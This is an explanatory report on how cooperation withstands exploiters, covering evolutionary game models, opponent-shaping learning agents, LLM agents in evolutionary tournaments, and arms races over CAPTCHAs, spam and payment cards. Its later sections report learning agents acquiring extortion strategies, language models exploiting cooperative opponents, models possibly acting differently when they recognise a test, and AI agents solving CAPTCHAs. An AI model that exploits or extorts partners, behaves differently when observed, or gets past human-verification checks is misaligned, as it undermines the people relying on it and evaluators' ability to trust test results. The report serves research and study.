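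With the payoffs used for the handshake, an honest person who spends 0.5 on scrutiny and finds an honest partner earns 2.5. One who accepts anybody earns 3*h*, where *h* is now the share of honest people, so scrutiny is worthwhile when *h* is below five-sixths. Dishonest people can then deal only with each other and earn 1, so honesty spreads. Above five-sixths, honest people stop checking and dishonest ones earn more than 4, so dishonesty spreads. The population therefore stays near one dishonest person in six. The perfect check in the trading example led to the same share, because its cost and its saving were the same.

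The argument depends on how hard the signs are to fake. If faking them reduced a cheat's payoff by *f*, the cheat would earn 5 − *f* from an honest partner. Honest people who give up some of their payoff to scrutinize partners earn 2.5, so faking would be the better strategy if *f* were below 2.5. Heller and Mohlin make this objection to all models in which visible preferences win trust, and *The red-beard evolutionary explanation of human sociality* raises it against emotional markers in particular.

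### When the ability to deceive evolves too

Heller and Mohlin respond by letting preferences evolve together with the ability to hide them. Each individual in a very large population has a level of sophistication and a set of preferences, which may differ from the payoffs that determine which types spread. Level 1 sophistication doesn't reduce an individual's payoff, but each higher level reduces it more. Individuals meet in random pairs and play a game with the same rules for both players.

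When two players are matched and one is more sophisticated, that player has some chance of deceiving the other. A successful deceiver sees its partner's preferences and can make the partner believe anything about what it will do. If neither player deceives the other, both see each other's preferences perfectly and play a Nash equilibrium based on them. A population is stable if all its types do equally well and no small group of newcomers can do better.

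The main theorem covers *generic* games, in which no two outcomes give a player the same payoff or have the same total payoff. In a stable population, everyone plays the efficient outcome, the one with the highest total payoff. The proof uses a version of the secret handshake. If some type did worse than it could against its own kind, mutants could invade by playing efficiently with each other and imitating that type in other matches.

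However, efficient play isn't always stable. Heller and Mohlin give an exact condition for its stability in games with a punishing action, which keeps the partner below the efficient payoff whatever the partner does. Both players must choose the same action in the efficient outcome, and *g* ≤ *c* must hold. *g* is the most a player can gain by unilaterally departing from that outcome, and *c* is the *effective cost of deception*, the lowest value of *k*ₙ/*q*ₙ over all levels above 1, where *k*ₙ is the cost of level *n* and *q*ₙ is the probability that someone at that level deceives someone at level 1.

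In the handshake example, *g* is 2, because a player who exploits a cooperator earns 5 instead of 3. A deceiver among level-1 cooperators earns 5 when the deception works and 3 when it doesn't, an average of 3 + 2*q*ₙ − *k*ₙ. If deceiving lowers the payoff by 1 and works 40 percent of the time, *c* is 2.5 and the deceiver averages 2.8, so cooperation is stable. If it works 60 percent of the time, *c* is about 1.7, the deceiver averages 3.2, and no stable population exists. Heller and Mohlin conjecture that in this second case, the population would cycle endlessly between naive cooperation and periods in which people of different sophistication play inefficiently.

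When cooperation is stable, everyone stays at level 1, because the gain from deception doesn't justify the payoff given up for it. In some other games, sophistication persists without benefiting anyone. Heller and Mohlin construct a stable population playing rock-paper-scissors in which nearly everyone gives up 1 unit of payoff for a skill that lets them beat only the few who lack it. The average payoff is close to −1, the lowest possible in the game itself.

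Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is stable only if players always see their partner's type in matches without deception. If they sometimes fail to, cooperation is unstable, however much deception reduces the deceiver's payoff. Perfect observation is hard even for human partners who know each other, and harder for strangers in a market. Outcomes less efficient than cooperation still can't be stable either, so the likely result is continual change rather than a permanent collapse into exploitation.

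### Cooperation that selects for deceivers

Cooperation can create a reason to deceive. McNally and Jackson (2013), in *Cooperation creates selection for tactical deception*, model repeated interactions in which cooperating lowers an individual's payoff by *c* and raises its partner's by *b*. Conditional cooperators try to help only those who help. Honest defectors never help and don't hide it, but receive help by mistake in a share *s* of interactions. Tactical deceivers never help either, but they try to hide it, which lowers their payoff by *d* and succeeds with probability *q*.

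A deceiver among conditional cooperators gets a payoff of *b*(*q* + *s* − *qs*) − *d*, while the cooperators get *b* − *c*. McNally and Jackson use *b* = 1.5, *c* = 0.5 and *s* = 0.2. With these values, if concealment works 80 percent of the time (*q* = 0.8), deceivers can invade when *d* is below 0.26. Cooperation then collapses, and honest defectors displace the deceivers, who still lose *d* when nobody is left to deceive. If concealment works half the time (*q* = 0.5), deceivers can't invade even when *d* is zero.

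Deceivers can persist if cooperators get better at spotting them as deception becomes more common. McNally and Jackson model this by setting *q* equal to the share of the population who are not deceivers. If *d* is 0.2, the population settles at about 68 percent conditional cooperators and 32 percent deceivers, and both types earn about 0.56. Cooperators would earn 1 without deceivers, and everyone would earn nothing if all defected, so the population keeps a little over half the benefit of cooperation.

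McNally and Jackson also looked for this effect in 24 primate species. They scored each species from 0 to 3 by whether its members form coalitions, share food and help care for others' young, then compared the scores with records of deception. More cooperative species had more records of deception, even after allowing for relative brain size, shared ancestry and how much research each species had received. This is weak evidence, as McNally and Jackson acknowledge, because the records are mostly anecdotes and the score records each behaviour only as present or absent. Species with richer social lives might also have more opportunities for both cooperation and deceit.

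### What copying costs

In the handshake model, the signal lowers imitators' payoffs as much as cooperators'. Increasing that loss therefore can't keep imitators out, since an imitator among handshakers always earns 2 more than the handshakers do. A mark that lowers payoffs protects cooperators only if exploiters lose more from it than cooperators do, and in this example the difference has to exceed 2. Heller and Mohlin's condition requires the same difference, adjusted for the chance that deception fails. In the example based on Frank's model, the required difference is 2.5 because honest people also lose 0.5 to scrutiny.

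The models make different assumptions about how hard it is to deceive. Frank's explanation assumes that faking emotion is hard, which is plausible for blushing but less so when the faker is a practised liar. McNally and Jackson cite Robert Trivers's theory that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others, because someone who believes a lie shows fewer signs of nervousness. If Trivers is right, people have already evolved an easier way to fake the signs that Frank relied on. McNally and Jackson's own model assumes that deceiving reduces fitness less than cooperating does. If it reduced fitness more, deceivers could never invade a population of conditional cooperators. The model therefore shows what follows from this assumption but doesn't test it.

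Heller and Mohlin leave the cost of deception open but keep it fixed, and each deceiver bears it in full. This suits a costly brain or a skill that takes years to learn. It suits a trick or a computer program less well, because the first exploiter may need a lot of effort to develop it, while later ones can copy it with almost none. CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use as a mark of humanity, depended on being harder for programs than for people. In the example where deception works 40 percent of the time, cooperation is stable when the skill has a cost of 1. If a shared tool cut that to 0.5, the effective cost would fall from 2.5 to 1.25, and cooperation would no longer be stable, even though the cooperators and their mark had not changed.

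## Repeated games and learning agents

Cooperators who keep meeting the same partner don't need a mark to recognise an exploiter, because they can go by what the partner did last time. They can then retaliate, and exploiters can't easily avoid this by mimicry, since they have to keep cooperating to pass for cooperators. Cooperation based on retaliation can still collapse, usually because cooperators stop retaliating.

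Suppose a player who cooperates in a round loses 1 point and gives the partner 3, and each round has a 90 percent chance of being followed by another. A pair then plays ten rounds on average. *Tit-for-tat* cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's previous move. The table lists the row player's expected total.

| | Against tit-for-tat | Against a constant cooperator | Against a constant defector |
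|---|---|---|---|
| Tit-for-tat | 20 | 20 | −1 |
| Constant cooperator | 20 | 20 | −10 |
| Constant defector | 3 | 30 | 0 |

A cooperator who meets a constant defector loses 10 without retaliating and 1 with retaliation, so the ability to retaliate saves 9 in each such meeting when first deployed. It also makes defection a poor strategy among cooperators, since a defector surrounded by tit-for-tat players earns 3 while they earn 20.

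### How retaliation drifts away

The political scientist Robert Axelrod argued, partly from a computer tournament won by tit-for-tat, that reciprocal cooperation is likely to evolve and to be stable. Boyd and Lorberbaum (1987) disagreed in *No pure strategy is evolutionarily stable in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma game*. Their result covers pure strategies, which never randomise, in games where players make no mistakes and the future matters enough.

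Evolutionary stability requires every rare alternative to do worse than the common strategy. In a long game, many alternatives differ from the common strategy only in situations that never come up, so they do exactly as well. Among tit-for-tat players, nobody defects, so a constant cooperator earns the same 20 as everyone else. Constant cooperators can therefore become more common by chance. If they make up a share *y* of the population, a lone defector earns 3 + 27*y*, which exceeds 20 once *y* is above about 63 percent.

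An invasion at that point does not have to end in collapse. Under replicator dynamics, the share of tit-for-tat players grows whenever defectors are present and tit-for-tat makes up more than one-eighteenth of the population. If a few defectors enter a population with 85 percent constant cooperators and 15 percent tit-for-tat players, they rise to slightly over half of the population. By then few constant cooperators are left to exploit, and tit-for-tat drives the defectors out. Constant cooperators end up at about 14 percent. In this model, cooperation is lost for good only if tit-for-tat has drifted below one-eighteenth before the defectors arrive, though in a small population chance could have the same effect.

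Tit-for-tat can be displaced without any defectors in the population. *Suspicious tit-for-tat* defects in the first round and then copies its partner. When it meets ordinary tit-for-tat, the two take turns defecting, and the ordinary player earns about 9. A more forgiving player, who retaliates only after two defections in a row, restores cooperation at once and earns 17. A small number of suspicious players therefore favours forgiving players over tit-for-tat, which weakens the deterrent against more persistent exploiters.

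García and van Veelen (2016) generalised the argument in *In and out of equilibrium I*, proving that if the game is likely enough to continue, every equilibrium has a neutral mutant that can drift in and give a second mutant an advantage. This two-step takeover, called an *indirect invasion*, can restore cooperation as well as destroy it. For example, suspicious tit-for-tat can drift into a population of constant defectors because both earn 0 there. A player who cooperates in the first two rounds and then copies its partner loses 1.9 on average against a constant defector but gains 17 against suspicious tit-for-tat, so it can invade once about 10 percent of the population plays suspicious tit-for-tat.

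### Mistakes and the effort of remembering

The result depends on nobody making mistakes. With occasional mistakes, every situation comes up sooner or later, so strategies that differ only in how they would respond to a defection no longer earn the same. Robert Boyd showed in *Mistakes allow evolutionary stability in the repeated prisoner's dilemma game* that a pure strategy can then be evolutionarily stable if it is the best response to itself after every possible sequence of moves. Constant defection can also be stable under these conditions, which limits how much this helps cooperation.

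Tit-for-tat copes badly with mistakes, since one accidental defection sets off a chain of retaliation. *Win-stay, lose-shift*, which repeats its last move after a good payoff and switches after a bad one, recovers within two rounds. If it defects by accident against a constant cooperator, it gets a good payoff and goes on defecting. Constant cooperators therefore earn less than win-stay, lose-shift players, which keeps them from drifting into the population and weakening its defence against defectors. Because it exploits them, win-stay, lose-shift is not quite a cooperator by this report's definitions. In the example, a constant defector earns about 16 from win-stay, lose-shift players, who earn 20 from each other.

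Retaliation may also take effort, if only to remember what the partner did. If this effort lowers the payoff of tit-for-tat players by 0.5 per partnership, they earn 19.5 with each other, while a constant cooperator among them earns 20. Constant cooperators then spread by selection instead of chance. *In and out of equilibrium II* (2019) studies small payoff penalties for complex strategies in general. It proves that mutants can displace constant defection only above some minimum share, while no equilibrium with more cooperation is safe from indirect invasion. Even so, the average level of cooperation in the model varies widely and can be zero.

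These costs have the same effect as the fee for the check in the trading market, but retaliation can decline even when it has no cost.

### How much of the time populations cooperate

Cooperators can have a large long-run advantage even if cooperation keeps collapsing, provided it returns quickly. Imhof, Fudenberg and Nowak (2005), in *Evolutionary Cycles of Cooperation and Defection*, modelled finite populations of constant defectors, tit-for-tat players and constant cooperators, with a small payoff reduction for playing tit-for-tat. The populations cycled from defection to tit-for-tat to constant cooperation and back to defection, but could still spend almost all their time playing tit-for-tat. This surprised the researchers because constant defection was the only *strict* Nash equilibrium, meaning that any player who switched strategy alone would do worse.

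The payoffs in the table give a similar result. Suppose 20 players copy each other, favouring those with higher average payoffs per round, and a new strategy either takes over or dies out before the next one appears. If selection is as strong as in the main example in *Picking strategies in games of cooperation* (García and Traulsen, 2025), the population cooperates about 76 percent of the time, nearly always through tit-for-tat. This is because tit-for-tat takes over a population of defectors in about one attempt in seven, while constant cooperators take a long time to replace tit-for-tat by chance. Without tit-for-tat, the population would defect almost permanently. The long-run advantage of retaliation is therefore about 1.5 per round, out of a possible 2, although tit-for-tat isn't stable.

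Population size matters a great deal. In the same calculation with 5,000 players, defection lasts almost forever, because tit-for-tat does better than defection only after about 280 players have adopted it, and it hardly ever spreads that far by chance. This result also depends on how rare new strategies are. If they arrive frequently, many retaliators may be present at once. Fudenberg and Imhof (2008) also found that population size matters, with cooperation prevailing most of the time if the population is neither too small nor too large.

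The choice of strategies also affects how much cooperation a model produces. García and Traulsen point out that including two cooperative strategies and one defecting strategy biases a model towards cooperation. When they added all the other strategies that respond only to the partner's last move, cooperation fell modestly. Some of the added strategies, such as cooperating once and then always defecting, would look pointless to most modellers, but they could become as common as constant defection.

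van Veelen, García and colleagues (2012), in *Direct reciprocity in structured populations*, removed the limit on strategies altogether. Any strategy that a simple machine with a finite number of internal states could carry out was a possible mutant. Populations again swung between cooperation and defection, but they spent substantially more time defecting. Cooperation became common when players were also somewhat more likely to meet others who used their own strategy. This is the least favourable of these results for retaliation alone, and probably the most relevant to exploiters who can invent new behaviour, because nobody chose the list of exploiters in advance.

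*No Strategy Can Win in the Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (García and van Veelen, 2018) reports that the cycles continued in populations of 512 and 1,024 players evolving under similar rules. García and van Veelen argue that the collapse of cooperation is inherent to evolution in these games, however sophisticated the players are. Earlier researchers had often treated it as a failure to learn and tried to prevent it by giving players better learning methods. García and van Veelen think the average level of cooperation depends more on which new strategies appear, and how often, than on how clever the players are.

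They also describe some experiments that ended too early to detect a collapse. In one from the 1990s, a population of 100 defectors evolved cooperation, but most runs lasted only 200 generations and the longest lasted 1,000. One study that found cycles ran for up to 90,000 generations.

Cycles can persist with or without chance. Nowak and Sigmund (1993), in *Chaos and the evolution of cooperation*, found that strategies responding only to the previous round could produce regular or chaotic swings even in an infinitely large population, where chance plays no part. They likened these swings to arms races between hosts and parasites. Bladon, Galla and McKane (2010), in *Evolutionary dynamics, intrinsic noise and cycles of co-operation*, showed that when a population's equations predict a spiral into a steady mix, random changes in numbers can keep a finite population oscillating by repeatedly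 pushing it away from that mix.

### Extortion

A player in a repeated game can exploit a cooperator in ways other than defection. In 2012 the physicists William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered strategies that let one player fix a relationship between the two players' long-run payoffs, whatever the other player does. With an *extortionate* strategy, the player sets this relationship to get most of the gain from cooperation.

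In the Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an extortioner can make its own gain over mutual defection three times its partner's. It does so by cooperating with these probabilities:

- 11/13 if both players cooperated in the previous round
- 1/2 if only the extortioner cooperated
- 7/26 if only the partner cooperated
- 0 if neither did

A partner who always cooperates earns 1.91 per round, and the extortioner earns 3.73. Their gains over 1 are 0.91 and 2.73, and these gains stay in a ratio of one to three, so a partner who defects to punish the extortioner also lowers its own payoff. A partner who adapts only to increase its own payoff will end up cooperating fully, which is also best for the extortioner.

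Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze pointed out in 2013 that such strategies do badly once they become common. When two extortioners meet, each one's gain has to be three times the other's, so both gains must be zero and each player earns 1. An extortioner also earns 1 against tit-for-tat, because tit-for-tat gives both players the same long-run payoff, while tit-for-tat players earn 3 from each other. Even a constant cooperator can invade a population of extortioners, since it earns 1.91 against them and they earn only 1 against each other. García and van Veelen cite later work in which extortion helps cooperation get started among defectors but is never the final outcome of evolution.

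Extortioners could avoid this problem by recognising and cooperating with each other. Adami and Hintze found that extortion could then be evolutionarily stable, but they expected the advantage to be short-lived because other players would evolve ways to defeat the recognition. In this case the exploiters rely on a signal to recognise each other, and their victims have a reason to copy it.

In 2013 Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin described the opposite of extortion. A *generous* player ensures that if the pair falls short of the payoffs from full cooperation, its own shortfall is larger than its partner's. Two generous players must cooperate fully, because neither's shortfall can be larger than the other's unless both are zero. Simulated populations evolved away from extortion and towards generosity. A generous player never earns more than its partner, but doing well against its own kind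 mattered more than winning individual contests.

That work kept payoffs fixed. A year later, Stewart and Plotkin also let players' contributions to cooperation evolve, with larger contributions producing larger benefits at a higher cost. Cooperation often collapsed, and average payoffs could fall even as the potential reward for mutual cooperation rose. The earlier example suggests how this can happen. If the benefit rises from 3 to 5 and the cost from 1 to 2.5, each player earns 2.5 per round from mutual cooperation instead of 2. But the larger benefit also raises a constant defector's total against win-stay, lose-shift players to about 26, more than the 25 those players earn from each other, so defection can invade.

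### Learners that shape other learners

In these evolutionary models, a player inherits or copies a strategy. Machine-learning agents can instead adjust their own strategies as they play, and one agent can try to influence what the other learns, which is called *opponent shaping*.

The first well-known method was LOLA (learning with opponent-learning awareness), which Jakob Foerster and colleagues presented in 2018. An ordinary learner treats its opponent's strategy as fixed. If its own strategy is *θ*₁, the opponent's is *θ*₂ and its expected payoff is *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂), it changes *θ*₁ in the direction that raises *V*₁ fastest. A LOLA agent instead tries to increase *V*₁(*θ*₁, *θ*₂ + Δ*θ*₂), where Δ*θ*₂ is the opponent's predicted next learning step. That step depends partly on *θ*₁, so the agent also considers how its behaviour affects what the opponent learns. For example, an agent that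 responds to defection with defection teaches its opponent not to expect a higher payoff from defecting.

In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two ordinary learners usually ended up defecting, while two LOLA agents usually learned something close to tit-for-tat and cooperated. When a LOLA agent played an ordinary learner, the LOLA agent earned more.

One-sided shaping can turn into extortion. In 2022 Christopher Lu and colleagues trained an agent over many complete learning histories of its opponent, so that it could plan beyond the opponent's next step. Against ordinary learners, it learned the kind of extortion that Press and Dyson had derived. When both sides used the method, they reached mutual cooperation. When first deployed, shaping therefore favours whoever has it, and that may well be the exploiter. Cooperators benefit later, if they get it too. The capability would look exploitative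 in a trial against partners who can't shape, but cooperative in a trial between two shapers.

LOLA is also inconsistent, because each agent assumes that its opponent is an ordinary learner, which is false when both use LOLA. An agent can instead model its opponent as a LOLA agent, but the opponent can then do the same, and so on. Foerster and colleagues tested one further level in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and found no additional gain, so this escalation seemed to stop early. Later researchers tried to remove the inconsistency directly by looking for a pair of learning rules that correctly predict each other. If the endless series of levels converges, it converges to such a pair, but it may not converge.

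Nearly all of this work involved two agents and small games. Shapers that cooperate with each other may still be open to indirect invasion in a population, because an agent that has stopped shaping would do just as well as long as everyone cooperates.

### Language models under selection

Language models can write, explain and revise strategies, so they could in principle produce new exploiters much faster than random mutation. Researchers have begun to put populations of these models under selection.

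*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) summarises an early experiment that Aron Vallinder and Edward Hughes published in 2024. Agents played a donor game, in which one player gives up resources to benefit another. After each generation, the better-scoring half survived, and new agents read the survivors' advice before writing their own strategies. Over ten generations, cooperation rose among agents built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did not rise reliably with Gemini 1.5, and fell with GPT-4o.

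New exploiters could appear in this experiment because every generation introduced new strategies. But nobody asked an agent to find a weakness in the current population, and the experiment ran for only ten generations, far fewer than the simulations in which cooperation collapsed. The generation counts aren't strictly comparable, since a model can rewrite a whole strategy in one generation. Even so, a cooperative population after ten generations is only weak evidence that cooperation would last.

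Selection may not have caused the changes either. If a model asked for a strategy tends to make the advice it receives a little kinder, cooperation would rise from one generation to the next even if the experimenters picked survivors at random. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that their design can't rule out such a bias. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* addresses it with a neutral condition, in which generations pass without selection. Its agents also don't know the rules of their market, so they can't plan around them, which makes any effect of selection easier to isolate. But this also means the experiment leaves out deliberate counter-adaptation, which is the main reason to expect language models to differ from genes.

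*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports seven tournaments, with almost 32,000 decisions by models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The models competed with classic strategies such as tit-for-tat, and players with higher scores became more common. The chance that a match would end after any round was 10 or 25 percent in the main tournaments and 75 percent in one stress test. With payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, tit-for-tat deters a constant defector only if the chance of another round is at least 50 percent. In the stress test that chance was 25 percent, too low for tit-for-tat's retaliation to deter constant defection.

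The models survived throughout and sometimes spread, but they behaved differently from one another. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents and punished defectors. OpenAI's kept cooperating even in hostile conditions, where doing so served them very badly. Anthropic's retaliated but were the quickest to forgive. In another test, a player that moved at random rejoined the population in every phase to keep it from settling. Exploiters could adapt to some extent, since a model could change its play during a match. But the classic strategies were fixed, and the random player was not designed to exploit anyone.

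A third design separates the writing of strategies from their use. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), models wrote aggressive, cooperative or neutral strategies in plain language, which the researchers turned into Python programs. Every program then played every other for 1,000 rounds. In some matches, each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed. The researchers also simulated populations in which successful strategies spread. Whether aggression or cooperation did better depended on which model had written the strategies. Selection could make an aggressive program more common, but no model revised its strategies after seeing what the others did. The results therefore apply more to first deployment than to the long run, despite the simulated selection.

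In her essay for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Tilli gives further reasons for caution about experiments of this kind. The classic games almost certainly appear in the models' training data, small changes in wording can alter how a model plays, and a model may behave differently if it recognises a test. Most importantly, an agent may cooperate because it is too poor a strategist to see how to exploit its partner, which would make the result falsely reassuring. The evidence she cites for weak strategic ability dates from 2024, so it may understate what newer models can do. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) extends the evolutionary work to newer models from several providers.

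Better models alone wouldn't fix the experimental design. Hammond and colleagues recommend evaluating agents against diverse co-players, which would help, but diverse co-players can still have fixed strategies. A more demanding experiment would show one group of agents the current population's strategies, reward them for exploiting that population, let the other agents respond, and continue well past the first period of stable cooperation. Measuring the long-run advantage would also require a matching run without the capability under study as a baseline.

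## Security arms races

Cryptographers have long judged their designs by imagining an opponent who has studied them. In the nineteenth century, the Dutch cryptographer Auguste Kerckhoffs argued that a cipher system should stay secure even if the enemy knows everything about it except the key. The mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened this to "the enemy knows the system". If a spy steals a cipher machine, its owners can change the key overnight, but designing a new machine would take years.

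The principle also applies to other defences. An *adaptive attack* is one designed with knowledge of the defence. Testing a defence against attacks that predate it measures its first-deployment advantage, while testing it against adaptive attacks gives an early estimate of its long-run advantage. That estimate tends to be pessimistic, because real attackers may never work out how the defence operates, or may find an easier target. The principle does not help to predict how long attackers will take to adapt, which has ranged from a few months to about a decade, depending on the defence.

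### CAPTCHAs

CAPTCHA stands for "Completely Automated Public Turing test to tell Computers and Humans Apart". The word "public" reflects Kerckhoffs's principle, since the puzzles were supposed to stay hard for programs even if everyone knew how websites generated them. *Explaining CAPTCHA* (Rijo, 2026) describes the original idea as economic. The task should take a person little effort but be expensive for software, so that opening thousands of accounts would cost a lot.

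Websites have used CAPTCHAs widely since about 2003. The earliest showed distorted letters for visitors to type. By 2014 programs could read such letters with over 99 percent accuracy, so this kind of puzzle lasted roughly a decade. Attackers also paid people in "CAPTCHA farms" to solve puzzles. Websites switched to photographs, sliding puzzles and analysis of how visitors behave on the page.

In *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs* (2023), Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues had 1,400 people solve 14,000 puzzles of the kinds found on popular websites and compared the results with those of the best programs in earlier research.

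| Type of puzzle | People's time (seconds) | People's accuracy | Programs' time (seconds) | Programs' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | Under 1 | 99.8% |
| reCAPTCHA tick box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| reCAPTCHA images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Geetest slider | 28–30 | Not available | 5.3 | 96% |

The programs were more accurate wherever figures exist for both, and usually faster. If people fail a test more often than programs do, passing it is evidence of being a program rather than a person. But the comparison is a little unfair to people. Searles and colleagues took the programs' figures from earlier studies instead of running the programs themselves, and vendors may have changed their puzzles since then. For distorted text, they counted how often participants agreed with each other, and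 agreement rose from 65 to 85 percent when they ignored differences in capitalization.

The puzzles also burden honest visitors. In a follow-up test, 174 of the 574 people who started a series of puzzles gave up before the end, although they would have earned money for finishing. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 users, concludes that the widely used reCAPTCHA v2 has "an immense cost and no security". "No security" is probably too strong, since even a puzzle that costs little to solve deters attackers who won't pay anything. But that small deterrent seems unlikely to justify so much wasted time.

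By 2026 the contest was less one-sided. United Nations University's *Why CAPTCHAs Are Losing Ground to AI* reports that researchers at ETH Zurich solved Google's image puzzles every time in 2024. But general-purpose AI agents, which use a web browser as a person would, do much worse on unfamiliar puzzles. *Open CaptchaWorld* tested them on 225 puzzles of 20 modern types. People solved 93.3 percent and the best agent about 40 percent, according to MBZUAI's *CAPTCHAs aren’t just annoying, they’re a reality check for AI agents*.

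Puzzles designed to defeat these agents worked even better. *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* (2026) describes puzzles that require users to drag, rotate and look repeatedly, and finds that agents often attend to the right part of the screen but choose the wrong action. According to the project page, people scored 98.8 percent and took 31 seconds per puzzle. The best agent, running on GPT-5.2, scored 5.9 percent and cost $6.02 per attempt, or about $100 per puzzle solved.

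The agents also struggled in *HLL* (2026), a benchmark of eight leading models. Their performance fell on cluttered web pages and collapsed when a solution had to include a valid record of the actions taken, according to The Brief's summary, *Can AI agents fool CAPTCHA tests like humans do?* (2026). Schneier (2026) recounts in *Are AIs Still Struggling with CAPTCHAs?* that even a Claude model so capable that Anthropic restricts access to it recently failed to pick the odd shape out of a set before the puzzle expired.

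These results mostly measure how well puzzles stop programs when first deployed. The ETH Zurich program was built for one kind of puzzle, but nobody had adapted the general agents to the puzzles they failed. Stronger models have appeared since the GPT-5.2 test. In *Are CAPTCHAs Still Bot-hard?*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues point out that vendors can easily switch to a new kind of puzzle when programs learn to solve an old one, much as cooperators can adopt a new tag. A solver that works on many kinds of puzzle would remove this advantage, and they propose one based on a model that handles images and text.

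Attackers can also pay people to solve puzzles, which limits what any puzzle can achieve. At a wage of $6 an hour, 31 seconds of work costs about 5 cents, so an attacker has no reason to spend $100 on an AI agent. *COGNITION* (2025) notes that commercial solving services have begun combining AI with human workers. In the long run, a good CAPTCHA therefore adds a small cost to each fake account, which may deter mass registration but not a profitable fraud.

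Google has started to move away from CAPTCHA puzzles. CommentCaMarche's *Ces nouveaux CAPTCHA de Google sont conçus pour résister aux IA* describes a version, in testing since April 2026, that asks suspicious visitors to scan a code with their phone. The phone then confirms to Google's or Apple's servers that it is genuine. An attacker would need access to real phones, which are harder to multiply than software, but honest people without a suitable phone can't pass either.

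### Spam

Spam filters have held up better than CAPTCHAs, even though spammers kept adapting. In 2012, spammers sent about 100 billion messages a day, and email providers blocked the overwhelming majority before they reached even a junk folder, according to economist Timothy Taylor's blog post *The Economics of Spam* (Conversable Economist, 2012). In the years before that, spam had made up 80 to 90 percent of all email (Conversable Economist, *Email Spam Declines?*, 2013). At 85 percent, a person with 20 genuine messages a day would have received about 113 spam messages a day without a filter.

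Spam persists because sending it costs almost nothing. *The Economics of Spam* (Rao and Reiley 2012) estimates that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million a year worldwide. At 100 billion messages a day, that is roughly $5 per million messages. A spammer whose messages are 99 percent blocked by a filter can still profit if he can send a hundred times as many.

Spammers also shifted from working independently with their own online shops to working within a specialised industry, according to a passage from the paper quoted in the blog post *The Economics of Spam by Rao and Reiley* (2012). Merchants supplied the goods, spammers did the advertising, and other groups sent the messages through networks of hijacked computers. According to the passage, proposals to end spam may fail because they ignore spammers' ability to adapt.

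Two features of email help the defenders keep up:

- Large providers can pool data from millions of mailboxes. Imagine that one recipient in a thousand reports a spam message, and that a provider blocks a campaign after 100 reports. A provider that receives a million copies will block the campaign after about 100,000. Ten small providers that receive 100,000 copies each, and don't share reports, will block almost nothing.
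- Sender authentication lets a provider check that a message really came from the domain in its address. The domain's owner publishes a list of servers that may send its mail, or adds a digital signature to each message. A spammer can then no longer forge a bank's address on mail to providers that enforce the check.

Authentication lets providers keep a record of how each domain has behaved, as players do with partners in a repeated game. It doesn't show that a sender is honest, since spammers can register domains of their own. But a spammer who abandons a domain with a bad record has to start again with one that has no record, and providers can treat unknown domains cautiously.

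Pooling helps defenders more as a provider grows, and the working-paper version of *The Economics of Spam* (2012) says these economies of scale helped concentrate email among a few companies. Pooling may therefore have reduced spam partly by making email users more dependent on large providers.

Users' gains against spam were expensive. Rao and Reiley put the annual cost of spam to American firms and consumers at almost $20 billion, about a hundred times the spammers' revenue. They found that email servers needed more than five times the capacity they would have needed without spam (quoted in Hern 2012, *The economics of spam*). Filters also put some genuine messages in the junk folder, just as strict hosts sometimes reject their own eggs.

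The long-run advantage of filtering may still be large, because email might have become unusable without it. The harm to people outside email is harder to measure. When spam declined in 2012, Taylor asked whether it had just moved elsewhere, as brood parasites switch hosts when one host's defences become too good.

### Payment cards

Chip cards almost completely stopped one kind of fraud, the use of counterfeit cards. A card's magnetic stripe holds the same data at every payment, so a criminal who copies the stripe can make a working duplicate. A chip instead uses a secret key to produce a new code for each payment. This design follows Kerckhoffs's principle, so the method can be public as long as the key stays inside the chip.

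Counterfeit fraud on British cards has fallen since 2008, apart from occasional small rises. UK Finance's *Annual Fraud Report 2026* (2026), from the trade body for British banks, attributes the fall to the introduction of chips in Britain and their later spread around the world. At first, criminals could still use copied magnetic stripes in countries whose shops didn't yet read chips. Unlike a CAPTCHA, the British defence therefore became more effective over the years, as more countries adopted chips.

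Criminals also turned to purchases that don't use the card's chip, such as those made online. The table compares the first and last years in the report's main series.

| | 2016 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Losses to counterfeit cards | £36.9m | £4.7m |
| Losses to remote purchases | £432.3m | £423.5m |
| All card fraud losses | £618.1m | £594.9m |
| Cases of card fraud | 1.82 million | 3.78 million |
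| Losses per £100 spent | 8.4p | 5.7p |

Card fraud losses per £100 spent fell by about a third between 2016 and 2025. At the 2016 rate, card fraud would have cost about £877 million in 2025, or £282 million more than it did. If counterfeit fraud had grown in line with card spending, it would have reached about £52 million, which is roughly £48 million more than its actual level. By the same calculation, remote purchase fraud accounts for about £190 million of the total difference.

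In money terms, then, fraudsters' move online hasn't cancelled the gain since 2016. These calculations cover every improvement in card security, so they can't isolate the effect of chips. They also start about a decade after British banks introduced chips, so they miss the years when much of the move online probably took place. A full estimate of the chip's long-run advantage would have to include those years and allow for the growth of online shopping, which would have attracted fraud even without chips.

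Remote purchase fraud cases, however, rose from 1.4 million in 2016 to 3.2 million in 2025, while the average loss fell from £300 to £132. Banks now often send customers a one-time passcode to approve an online payment, and criminals trick customers into revealing it. UK Finance thinks such checks have reduced the average loss. More people now have to deal with a stolen payment, although banks refund almost all cases.

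Other criminals persuade victims to make the payment themselves, which no check on the card can prevent. Losses from this kind of fraud rose from £421 million in 2020, the first year with comparable figures, to £576 million in 2025. Total losses, including those from card fraud and other unauthorised payments, rose from £1.20 billion to £1.28 billion. Losses from unauthorised payments therefore fell, but by less than losses from payments made by victims rose. The figures don't show how many criminals switched from one kind of fraud to the other.

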